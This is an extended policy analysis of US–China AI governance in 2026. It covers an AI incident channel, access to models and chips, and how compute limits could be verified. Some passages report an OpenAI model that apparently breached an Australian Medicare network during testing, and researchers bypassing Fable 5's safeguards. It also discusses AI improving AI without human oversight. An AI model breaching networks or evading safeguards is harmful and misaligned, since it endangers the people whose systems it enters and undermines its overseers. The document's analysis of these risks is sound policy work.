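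| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it went back over billions of test and training runs. It then took another 29 days to email the agency, using an address meant for tips from the public. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, until a daily check of the inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*).

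A perfect hotline between Washington and Canberra would have saved at most the last nine of those 92 days. During the first 83, only people working for OpenAI could have raised the alarm, and they may not have known about the breach for the first 54 or so. A channel between Washington and Beijing would have the same limitation unless companies had to monitor their agents and report serious incidents quickly.

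The delay might be shorter in the hospital case, because a crashed appointment system is easier to notice than a breach that only viewed some statistics, and developers are now watching for such breaches. But it could also be longer, because a company might hesitate to tell anyone in China that its unreleased model had apparently committed a crime there.

The Medicare breach also shows the problem with a high threshold. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records or deleted data. An official who read that would probably not have called the breach a threat to national security. Yet by 24 September the Australian government was dealing with three other systems that might have been compromised, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). If officials wait until they are sure that an incident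 is serious, they will miss the days when a warning is most useful. A better rule might require a short notice whenever an AI agent enters a government, hospital or utility network in the other country, and let officials judge its seriousness later.

Such a rule would need the companies' cooperation. Bessent told Axios that American reviews of new models are voluntary, though the administration reserves the right to intervene if a company goes ahead despite safety concerns. Companies have reported some incidents voluntarily, and a government could pass those reports on, so Al-Sayed goes a little too far in calling an incident channel pointless without state regulation of AI companies. But Washington can't promise Beijing prompt warnings if it depends on companies' goodwill to learn of incidents.

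### What earlier lines achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Moscow–Washington hotline in August 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the American government had needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The hotline used teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular memory, because written messages are easier to translate accurately and give leaders time to think.

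The hotline first proved useful in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it. He used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why they were flying, so that Moscow would not think the United States was joining the war. An AI channel would have much the same purpose. But Johnson could explain the flights because he had ordered them, while an American president might not know what a company's AI agent was doing in Shanghai.

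The nuclear risk reduction centres, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, do more routine work. Their staff exchange short, formatted notices around the clock, mainly about missile launches and other activities covered by arms control agreements. Under the New START treaty alone, the American and Russian centres exchanged more than 25,000 notices between 2011 and early 2023. Al-Sayed thinks a similar system for AI would force governments to settle practical questions about who reports what. She also points out that the comparison is limited mainly because the centres report on what governments do with their own weapons, while private companies build and run frontier models.

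In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to also use the centres to warn each other of serious cyber incidents. This is the closest precedent for an AI channel, and its record is discouraging. The Obama administration used the link in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American presidential election, but the interference was already well under way. A channel can clear up an accident but offers little protection against deliberate acts by the other side.

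The record between Washington and Beijing is worse. Lim and Kok write that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. President Jiang Zemin took a call from President Bill Clinton a week later. Officials in Washington again struggled to get an answer in 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. The Chinese defence ministry refused, and later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

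Communication failed in 2023 because the Chinese side chose not to talk, not because of the equipment. Chinese officials often cannot speak in a crisis until their leaders have settled on a position. Some Chinese strategists also believe that crisis lines encourage the American military to take more risks near China's coast, because it can count on a phone call if something goes wrong. An AI channel might do better if a private company caused the incident, because neither government would have to defend a decision of its own.

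### Could a channel do harm?

A government could use the channel to give false reassurance. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter protested over the hotline, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops. Carter said publicly that this was false. A government that had deliberately attacked a hospital could similarly blame a runaway AI agent.

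With AI, even an honest reassurance can be wrong. A company may believe it has stopped an agent when a copy is still running on another computer. The first message should therefore separate what the sender knows from what it assumes, and give a time for the next update. It could include something the other side can check, such as the addresses of the computers the agent used, which the hospital could compare with its own records.

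A warning could also reveal how the sender gathers intelligence. If Washington learned of the breach because it was already spying on the hospital's network, it could not explain how it knew without exposing the operation. To reduce this risk, the two governments could let the first message leave out how the sender learned of the incident, though the other side would then have less reason to believe the warning.

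Secrecy is likely to keep some of the most dangerous incidents out of the channel. In the spring of 2026, according to Huxiu's account of a CNN report, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst rejected the report. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) treats this as a narrow escape. But the Pentagon would have had little reason to tell Beijing that it had nearly boarded a Chinese ship by mistake.

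Huxiu suggests that this near miss led to the incident channel. Its reason is that CNN published the story two days before the New York talks. There is no other evidence for the link, and neither government has connected the two.

Finally, the channel might go unused. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism was easily within reach, but the question was whether the two countries would use it effectively. They could reduce this risk by using the channel before there is a crisis. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Officials who exchanged small notices every month would already know one another's names and forms when an urgent message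 arrived.

The nuclear centres partly support this argument. Their staff had years of practice because treaties required constant notices. Despite this practice, Russia stopped sending its New START notices in 2023, after relations with the United States had collapsed over Ukraine. China's past silences were also political, so monthly practice might not have made Jiang answer the phone in 1999.

Routine contact would probably help most if the person on duty had to do very little. The two governments could require only that each message be acknowledged within an hour, which a junior official could do without waiting for the leadership to agree on a position. They could practise with minor cases, such as an agent that had probed a public website and done no damage. Even this may be more than the current American administration wants. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology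 adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Acknowledging a message is far from global governance, though requiring a company to open its records to Chinese investigators might look much more like it.

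## Could access to models and chips become part of a deal?

Access could become part of a deal, though probably not as a simple trade of American technology for Chinese restraint. Both governments have their own reasons to keep the most dangerous models away from criminals and thieves, so they could promise to do so without asking for anything in return. Delaying the release of open-weight models would disadvantage China more than the United States, so the Chinese government would probably want something for it. The obvious incentives are advanced chips and access to models like Claude Mythos, but American politics makes both very hard to offer.

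### Four kinds of access

"Access to AI" can mean four different things, and different people control each of them.

| Kind of access | What it allows | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model through a company's service | Sending it requests while the company watches for misuse | The developer, and its government through export controls |
| Holding the weights | Running and changing the model without the developer | The developer, until it publishes the weights or a thief copies them |
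| Testing a model before release | Learning what it can do in time to prepare | The developer, and any government that requires a test |
| Buying or renting chips | Training an equivalent model | Chip companies, the US Commerce Department, and the Chinese government, which can stop its companies from buying |

A developer can let a foreign government test a model without handing over the weights. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute tried to get past the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). No Chinese institute is known to have had the same chance with an American frontier model.

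Chips take the longest to produce benefits but give a country the most independence. A company that buys chips still needs engineers, data and months of training to produce a model, but no foreign company can then switch that model off. A company can also rent computing power from a data centre in another country instead of buying chips.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had closed its services to China before it announced Mythos. In September 2025 it also barred companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities, according to Senate committee testimony given on Anthropic's behalf by Chhabra (2025), who had helped lead the American delegation in Geneva the year before. The ban does not seem to have stopped Chinese companies from using Anthropic's products, according to *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a Bloomberg report published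 in Deccan Chronicle.

In April 2026 Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which let chosen organisations use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems. MacCarthy and Schonander write that by July it had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Fortune (2026) reported that institutions in Japan and South Korea took part. The Chinese think tank that asked for access in Singapore that spring was asking for something Anthropic had already given to several American allies.

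China still benefits a little from Glasswing. When a member fixes software used worldwide, Chinese users get the fix too, as China Books Review's *Before parity* points out. But the Chinese government has encouraged its companies to replace foreign software with Chinese products, which Glasswing's members have little reason to check. *Before parity* suggests that this policy could leave China more exposed than American sanctions do.

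### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, passes risky requests to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of defenders.

Three days later, Anthropic received an export control order to suspend access to both versions for every foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use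 of export controls on frontier models.

The order applied to allies as well as China. It followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, so it was not a neutral judge. But if its tests were right, the US government was denying foreigners an ability they could get from a Chinese company.

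Accounts differ slightly on which models returned and when. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies, in a letter that did not mention Fable 5. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, and Bove (2026) notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but two weeks later MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that the government was still restricting Mythos 5 to approved American users.

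Anthropic's announcement largely reconciles these accounts. The company said that Mythos 5 had returned only for a set of American organisations, and that it was still working with the government to readmit its other partners, including foreign ones. So by mid-July people in any country that Anthropic serves could use Fable 5, but only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. It is unclear whether a formal order or an understanding between Anthropic and the government kept the foreign partners out. Nothing changed for users in China, which Anthropic does not serve.

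### What China has complained about

On 4 August Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Chinese officials were increasingly anxious about Mythos. The officials feared that someone could use models like Mythos as a weapon against China and questioned why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes. A later Bloomberg article in Deccan Chronicle repeats the main points.

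The same sources said that China planned no immediate action against American developers. But officials were preparing possible responses, such as sanctions or adding American companies to a restricted list, in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies, according to the summary in InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026). Such a penalty would hardly hurt Anthropic, which does no business in China, as The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* notes.

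Chinese state media made different demands in public. On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian, the state-media account that later described the November agenda, said the United States must prove that its AI companies follow the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits before any "substantive" talks. It also wanted the two sides to jointly define the line between real security threats and mere competition. Bloomberg's report on the post mentions no demand for Mythos. The evidence that China wants access to the model therefore comes from anonymous officials and the think tank's request, and the Chinese government is not known to have made access a condition for talks.

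### Why it is hard to take back open weights

The June order took effect within hours because Anthropic could refuse every request sent to Fable 5. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people in many countries would have had copies by 12 June, and the order could not have erased those copies. The US government could have told American websites to delete the files and prosecuted anyone who kept sharing them, but it could not have done the same everywhere else.

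Many of the safeguards would also have disappeared. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic runs these alongside the model, so someone who downloaded the weights could leave them out. Running a large model would still require expensive hardware, which would stop some amateurs, but a criminal group could rent the hardware.

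This makes open-weight models an awkward subject for both governments. MacCarthy and Schonander write that almost all Chinese models are open because Chinese developers want them built into technical systems at home and abroad. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI. But Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Chinese authorities were also discussing curbs on foreign access to the most capable Chinese models.

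American policy is just as mixed. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised open models for their "geostrategic value" and encouraged American companies to make them. A year later, Quartz reported that the US government was exploring whether to limit American companies' use of Chinese open models. Shortly before the September summit, Semafor's *The US and China are driven by their own insecurities* described a "rancorous debate" on the question. Neither the American limits nor the Chinese curbs are known to have become rules.

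The two ideas would also have different effects. A rule about which models American companies may use could protect them from hidden faults or from depending on a rival, but a terrorist could still download the same models. Chinese curbs on foreign access could do more to keep a dangerous model from spreading, even if China only wanted to stop foreign competitors from copying it. The curbs would have to cover downloads inside China too, since a single user there could post a copy abroad.

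The June order may have made China less willing to give up open release. Fortune pointed out that if Washington put export controls on other companies' models too, foreign organisations could lose access to the best American ones, and open models would be an alternative. Each time the United States cuts off access, foreign banks and ministries have another reason to choose open models, which no government can withdraw, and most of the best open models are Chinese.

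### Disputes over distillation

A company can copy some of a stronger model's abilities without access to its weights. In a process called distillation, it sends the model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. It can start with an ordinary customer account, and spreading the questions over many accounts makes the distillation harder to detect.

CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed* says that three large American developers have reported such copying. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts, and Alibaba had not responded by the end of August. According to Fudan University, a White House memorandum issued before the May summit alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" based mainly in China. In July, after Moonshot released a model said to rival some of the best American ones, Bessent threatened sanctions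 over intellectual property theft.

China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations had no basis in fact or law and called the threats a form of "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). A commentary in Science and Technology Daily, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), accused Anthropic of disparaging Chinese companies to make its own technology look superior. Anthropic has a commercial motive, while Chinese state media have a political one. It is unclear how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models.

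The dispute makes it harder for Washington to offer access as part of a deal. American officials who believe the accusations will worry that a Chinese bank given access to a model to check its software could pass the model's answers to a Chinese developer. Limiting the bank's use of the model would reduce this risk, but also the amount of code the bank could check.

### Chip controls and the Shenzhen summit

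The two governments bargain over chips mainly in their trade talks. In October 2025, they agreed in Busan, South Korea, to a truce that suspended some controls on both sides. ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) explains that the United States paused its Affiliates Rule, which extends export restrictions to companies owned by restricted firms, and China paused new controls on rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need.

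In December 2025 Trump signalled that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell China its H200, a powerful chip but not its best. According to the Fudan commentary, the Commerce Department later approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each. But the US government wanted a share of the revenue, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese officials worry about tampering. Reportedly, no H200s had reached China by late May. CSIS blames Communist Party restrictions on purchases, while the Fudan commentary also cites the American conditions.

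The United States tightened its controls on advanced chips again on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The new rule requires export licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because the Commerce Department saw a high risk that buyers there would divert them to China. It also requires data centres anywhere in the world to get an American licence before using advanced chips to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Chinese companies had been renting computing power abroad to train their models.

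The rule was at least partly a response to American politics. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), the Commerce Department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, though Trump also often takes tough action on technology before meeting Xi. China's foreign ministry said the rule ran counter to "common understandings between the two countries", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026).

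The new rule also shows how hard it is to keep chip restrictions separate from safety talks. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reported that Bessent's Treasury helped draft the latest curbs. Bessent also leads the SI Dialogue for the United States, so Chinese officials who discuss AI safety with him know that his department is working to restrict their country's computing power.

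China's response so far has been restrained. In late November it extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, which are important to the electronics industry, and waited to see how Washington would enforce the chip rule, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). It did not publicly withdraw from the AI talks. No SI Dialogue session is known to have taken place in November, but there is no public evidence that the chip rule was the reason.

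### What each side could promise

The least controversial promise would be to keep dangerous models from non-state actors, as Bessent proposed in May. Companies that sell models as a service would have to check their customers' identities and turn some away. American developers would lose some business and their customers some privacy, though Anthropic already goes further with Mythos 5. Chinese developers would give up about as much for the models they host themselves. But the promise would achieve little in China if it left out open-weight models. If it covered them, companies would have to stop publishing their most capable ones, because they cannot check who downloads a model. The same wording could therefore impose very unequal duties on the two countries.

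They could also promise to protect model weights from theft. A thief who copies the weights of a closed model can use it as freely as anyone can use an open one. Better security costs money and slows research, since fewer employees can work with the weights directly, but each side would want it anyway. It would therefore suit the "parallel" approach proposed by Matt Sheehan at Carnegie and endorsed by MacCarthy and Schonander, in which each side acts for its own reasons, not only because the other has agreed to do the same. A duty to guard weights would have little effect on models whose developers publish them.

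A promise not to steal from each other would be a much bigger concession, because both countries' intelligence agencies would have to leave valuable targets alone. China would give up more than the United States while American models are ahead. *Before parity* assumes, without offering evidence, that China is directing its whole intelligence apparatus at Mythos. Careful theft leaves few traces, so neither government could be confident that the other was keeping its word.

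Delaying the open release of models above a capability threshold would give defenders more time. According to *Before parity*, Anthropic's founder expected Chinese and open-source developers to match Mythos within six to twelve months. If a Chinese company did so in January 2027 and published the weights at once, defenders would have had nine months since Anthropic announced Mythos to repair their systems. A six-month delay would give them fifteen. During the delay, the company could sell access through its own service, with safeguards, but it might lose developers to a rival that published sooner.

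China would give up much more than the United States under such a rule, because open release is central to Chinese developers' strategy. The United States would also have to restrain its own open-model developers, whom the Action Plan encourages. The delay would do little for a Chinese hospital that had no help finding the flaws in its software, so Chinese officials could fairly ask why their companies should wait while only Glasswing's members prepared.

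*Before parity* proposes a rule that would bind the leader instead. When a new model crosses a defined threshold above the state of the art, its developer would observe a "defensive catch-up period", and China would do the same if one of its models overtook the American ones. For now this would mostly restrain American companies. The governments could combine the two rules, so that American developers held back their most dangerous new models for a time and Chinese developers held back the weights when they caught up. This exchange would not require any transfer of chips.

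Finally, each side could help the other defend its software. *Before parity* suggests that, in return for Chinese restraint, the United States could let an agreed group of important Chinese companies have their software checked with Mythos. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, with a cap on the companies' use of the model. American intelligence agencies could no longer exploit any flaws the companies then repaired. The companies would have to open their code to Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called China's ruling party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments, as The Next Web reports. The industry analyst Paul Triolo calls Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive" in Washington.

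Vulnerability reports would be much easier to exchange, because a company can describe a flaw without giving anyone access to its model. Each government would give up the chance to exploit the flaws its companies reported. The United States would take an extra risk, because under China's two-day reporting rule the Chinese government might learn of a flaw before the company repaired it.

### The case for keeping chips and access out

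MacCarthy and Schonander want the safety talks to be an exchange of practices, not a negotiation, and would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models out of the discussion. In their view, China should not get better chips in return for restricting its open models, and the United States should not use the talks to hold back Chinese AI. Excluding these issues would also let American politicians who want tighter controls support the talks without giving anything up.

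Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, also wants separate talks, but for a different reason. According to Domino Theory, he thinks China sees the American interest in safety as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up. He would combine narrow talks on safety with tighter export controls, to give the United States time to work out good rules for AI and then press China to adopt them. Anthropic similarly argues that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush releases and test them less. Bessent has also said that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China had the lead he thinks the United States has.

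These arguments work well for an exchange of information, because if experts only compare how they test models, neither side gives up anything it would want a concession for. They are weaker for the constraints on both countries' AI that McGuire himself wants. China would be limiting its AI programme while the United States kept tightening chip controls to slow it further, and it is hard to see why China would agree unless it feared the same dangers enough to act alone.

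### Would China accept restraint without them?

Several Chinese commentators treat chips and safety as one subject. The Fudan commentary calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. An article in China-US Focus argues that being cut off from advanced models and computing resources would itself gravely threaten China's national security. On that view, an American offer to discuss safety but not chips leaves out one of China's main safety concerns.

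Some Western experts also see a link between access and safety cooperation. Triolo doubts that cooperation on safety can survive what Anthropic calls "sharper competitive denial", and thinks that describing Chinese progress as theft makes technical talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations told The Wire China that export controls were "an act of aggression" that had failed to stop China from building powerful AI, so Washington should consider loosening them in return for a pact on AI safety.

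China's behaviour in 2026 supports only part of this case. In May it agreed to hold talks, and Greer said chip controls had not been a major topic. In September it agreed to the SI Dialogue and the incident channel without any known concession on chips. Xi also met Trump days after the November rule. These steps show that China will talk while the controls remain. But none of them required it to limit a model or delay a release, so they don't show that it would do either without getting something in return.

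The H200 sales suggest that chips may also give Washington less leverage than Mallaby assumes. China could have bought hundreds of thousands of H200s but took none in the first months, and Chinese-made AI chips already made up more than 41% of shipments in the Chinese market in 2025, according to the Fudan commentary. Chinese negotiators might care more about Nvidia's newest chips or the machines that make advanced chips, which Washington is much less willing to sell.

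Timing would be a further obstacle to any trade. A chip that reaches China remains useful for years, while a Chinese developer could end a release delay at any time, so American officials would not want to deliver the chips first. Washington can withdraw access to a hosted model in an afternoon, as the June order showed, which makes that access safer for the United States to offer but worth less to China. The two governments could try trading in stages, with a batch of chips for each release that a Chinese company delayed. But China would then depend on repeated American approvals, and the Fudan commentary says China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair access to the market.

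## What could a commitment on frontier capabilities limit, and how could it be checked?

The United States and China could promise to limit how companies release models, how much computing power they use for training, what the models can do, or how far AI may develop new AI without people in charge. Each government might keep the mildest of these promises for its own benefit, so those promises need little checking. Stricter limits need verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping a commitment. Some verification methods are available now, but the most precise ones still need a lot of development. A limit on computing power also becomes harder to check each year because training is getting cheaper.

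### Six commitments, from weakest to strongest

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, called training compute. Two of the commitments below use this measure, and the others depend on meetings, release plans, test results or who is directing the research.

| Commitment | What it covers | What triggers it | What each side has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
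| Exchange of testing practice | Evaluation methods | A scheduled meeting | Explain how it tests for agreed risks |
| Parallel tests before release | New frontier models | A developer's plan to release one | Have its own developers test the model first and act on the results |
| Notice of large training runs | Training runs | A planned run above a set number of operations | Tell the other government before the run starts |
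| Red lines on abilities | What a model can do | A test result above an agreed capability threshold | Stop the release, or stop further training |
| Cap on training compute | The size of training runs | A run that would exceed the cap | Forbid the run |
| Ban on AI that improves AI without human direction | AI research | An AI system that designs or trains a successor without human approval | Forbid such work |

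Exchanging testing practices wouldn't change any model, but it matters for stricter commitments because the two governments can't agree on which test results are too dangerous until each knows how the other gets its results.

If both governments promised to test models before release, each would apply its own rules to its own companies. The Trump administration already reviews new models before release, under a system that Dylan Welch of the German Marshall Fund describes as voluntary in name only. China could add tests for extreme risks to the compulsory checks its companies already face. Developers would need to decide in advance which test results they could not accept. Some have done this in published safety frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One example is a finding that a model could help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of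 mass destruction.

A rule that applies only at release would not cover models that companies use internally. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version of a general capability index, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Unreleased models can also do damage, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed.

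If each government notified the other of large training runs, the commitment would cover models at this earlier stage. The other government would have time to ask questions but no right to object. American and Russian officials used to notify each other of missile launches in much the same way. The notice would have to arrive before the run began, because the largest data centres work very fast. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimates that the largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A single run using all of that capacity could reach 10²⁶ operations, a common legal threshold for frontier models, in about two days.

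Red lines would limit dangerous abilities directly, as the scientists at IDAIS-Beijing proposed in 2024. The governments would have to turn each line into a test with a pass mark. For example, "helps to build a biological weapon" could mean any measurable help, or enough help for a beginner to succeed. The governments would also have to decide whether testers should switch off a model's safeguards, and what happens when a model crosses a line. The scientists' 2023 statement called for an immediate shutdown. A milder rule could let the developer keep the model and offer it only to approved defenders, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.

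A cap on training compute avoids arguments about how to test models, since an operation is the same in both countries. But there is little agreement on where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name a limit. The strictest limit is 10²⁴ operations per training run, and the two loosest are a thousand times higher. A cap also doesn't directly limit how dangerous a model can be, only how much computation is used to train it.

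The ban on AI that improves AI is aimed at "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system builds a better one, which then builds a better one still. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". But it would be hard to define which research to ban. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising. A ban on all AI-led research would stop work that is already routine, while a ban on only unsupervised research might allow a manager to approve hundreds of experiments a day without reading them.

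A milder version has a clearer trigger. 机器之心 reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that a company wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research, so that testers can examine it first. An inspector could check a date more easily than the quality of supervision.

Some researchers want to go much further than any of these rules. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues describe a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029, publish all AI research and delay superintelligence until 2040. They recommend this plan but do not expect it to happen.

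### Exchange, red lines or mutual limits

American specialists disagree about how ambitious the governments should be. Sheehan favours parallel commitments, which each government would make without asking for anything in return. MacCarthy and Schonander agree, but they don't think the talks should aim even for shared norms at this stage. Their model is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They believe each leader already held this view, so the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it.

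Triolo proposes red lines that would also cover autonomous military escalation, as part of a "crisis management mechanism". In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, he writes that Claude Mythos has created a need for "guardrails, crisis channels, and defensive cooperation". He also suggests that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" that would help it defend its critical infrastructure. Triolo does not regard this as arms control. Under a crisis mechanism, a government that crossed a line might only have to explain itself, whereas crossing the scientists' red lines would force a shutdown.

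McGuire wants agreements that would constrain development in both countries. MacCarthy and Schonander object that this would turn the dialogue into an arms control negotiation. They accept that red lines and limits on release might come eventually, but only after the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

The disagreement depends partly on which restraint they have in mind. If the United States tests its own models for help with biological weapons, Americans are safer whether or not China does the same, so testing is a good subject for parallel commitments. But a country that capped its training compute alone could fall behind while its rival built the dangerous system anyway. McGuire is therefore right that serious limits on development would need a deal. But he also wants tighter export controls to preserve the American lead, and Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that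 China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place.

Parallel commitments can also lapse quietly. If a new American administration stopped testing models, China would have no agreement to point to. But parallel commitments can start quickly, and companies can make them too. In late November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out voluntary steps that Anthropic was taking. According to 机器之心, these included delaying the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

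### What an inspector would look for

Suppose the two governments capped training runs at 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so one chip would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or roughly 8,000 years, to reach the cap. To reach it in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a developer would need about 32,000 chips.

An inspector would have two jobs. One is to check that what a country has declared is true, and the other is to check that it has declared everything. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 interviews with experts to work out how governments could do both for projects that use thousands of chips for months. They identified six largely independent sources of evidence:

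- security features inside the chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Declarations are the easiest place to start, since companies can keep the records themselves. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log all its computing, including the type of work, the user and the model. They acknowledge that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. With much stronger auditing, they think the error could be kept to about 6%.

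Even an error of 6% could be too large. At a site with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, it would be equivalent to 90,000 chips, almost three times as many as the forbidden run needs. The run would take up only about 2% of the site's capacity, so a company could hide it among ordinary work in a data centre it had openly declared.

Counting chips would help to find undeclared computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one essential machine. Tracing chips that are already in use is harder. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators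 could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. That would be enough for some 30 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

China's own chips already have a large share of the Chinese market, so a count based on TSMC's records would be incomplete. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories, and the Chinese government would surely ask for equal access to American data centres.

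On-site inspection has precedents. According to Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, American regulators have stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, but those inspectors work for the US government. The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to what the United States and China would need, since it lets one member demand a short-notice inspection in another, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, and the two countries have no comparable arrangement for AI.

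An inspector can count the chips in a building without learning what they are computing. To provide that information, chips could log their own activity and protect the logs from tampering. Some of the necessary security features are already common, but each country would have to trust the companies that designed the chips. Chinese officials already worry that Americans might tamper with the H200s they sell to China, so they would have little reason to trust logs from American chips.

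The two sides could monitor computing clusters with devices that both have examined. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes between a cluster and the outside world. Someone would still have to compare this record with the declared work. Inspectors could also repeat a small part of a declared training run to see if they get the same result. They could measure electricity use to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done.

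These methods are not ready for a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the field as "technically feasible in principle but unevenly mature in practice". Baker and colleagues think a determined state could get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress. They recommend pilot projects and attempts to break the devices before anyone relies on them. They also warn that verification could expose company secrets and concentrate power with whoever runs it.

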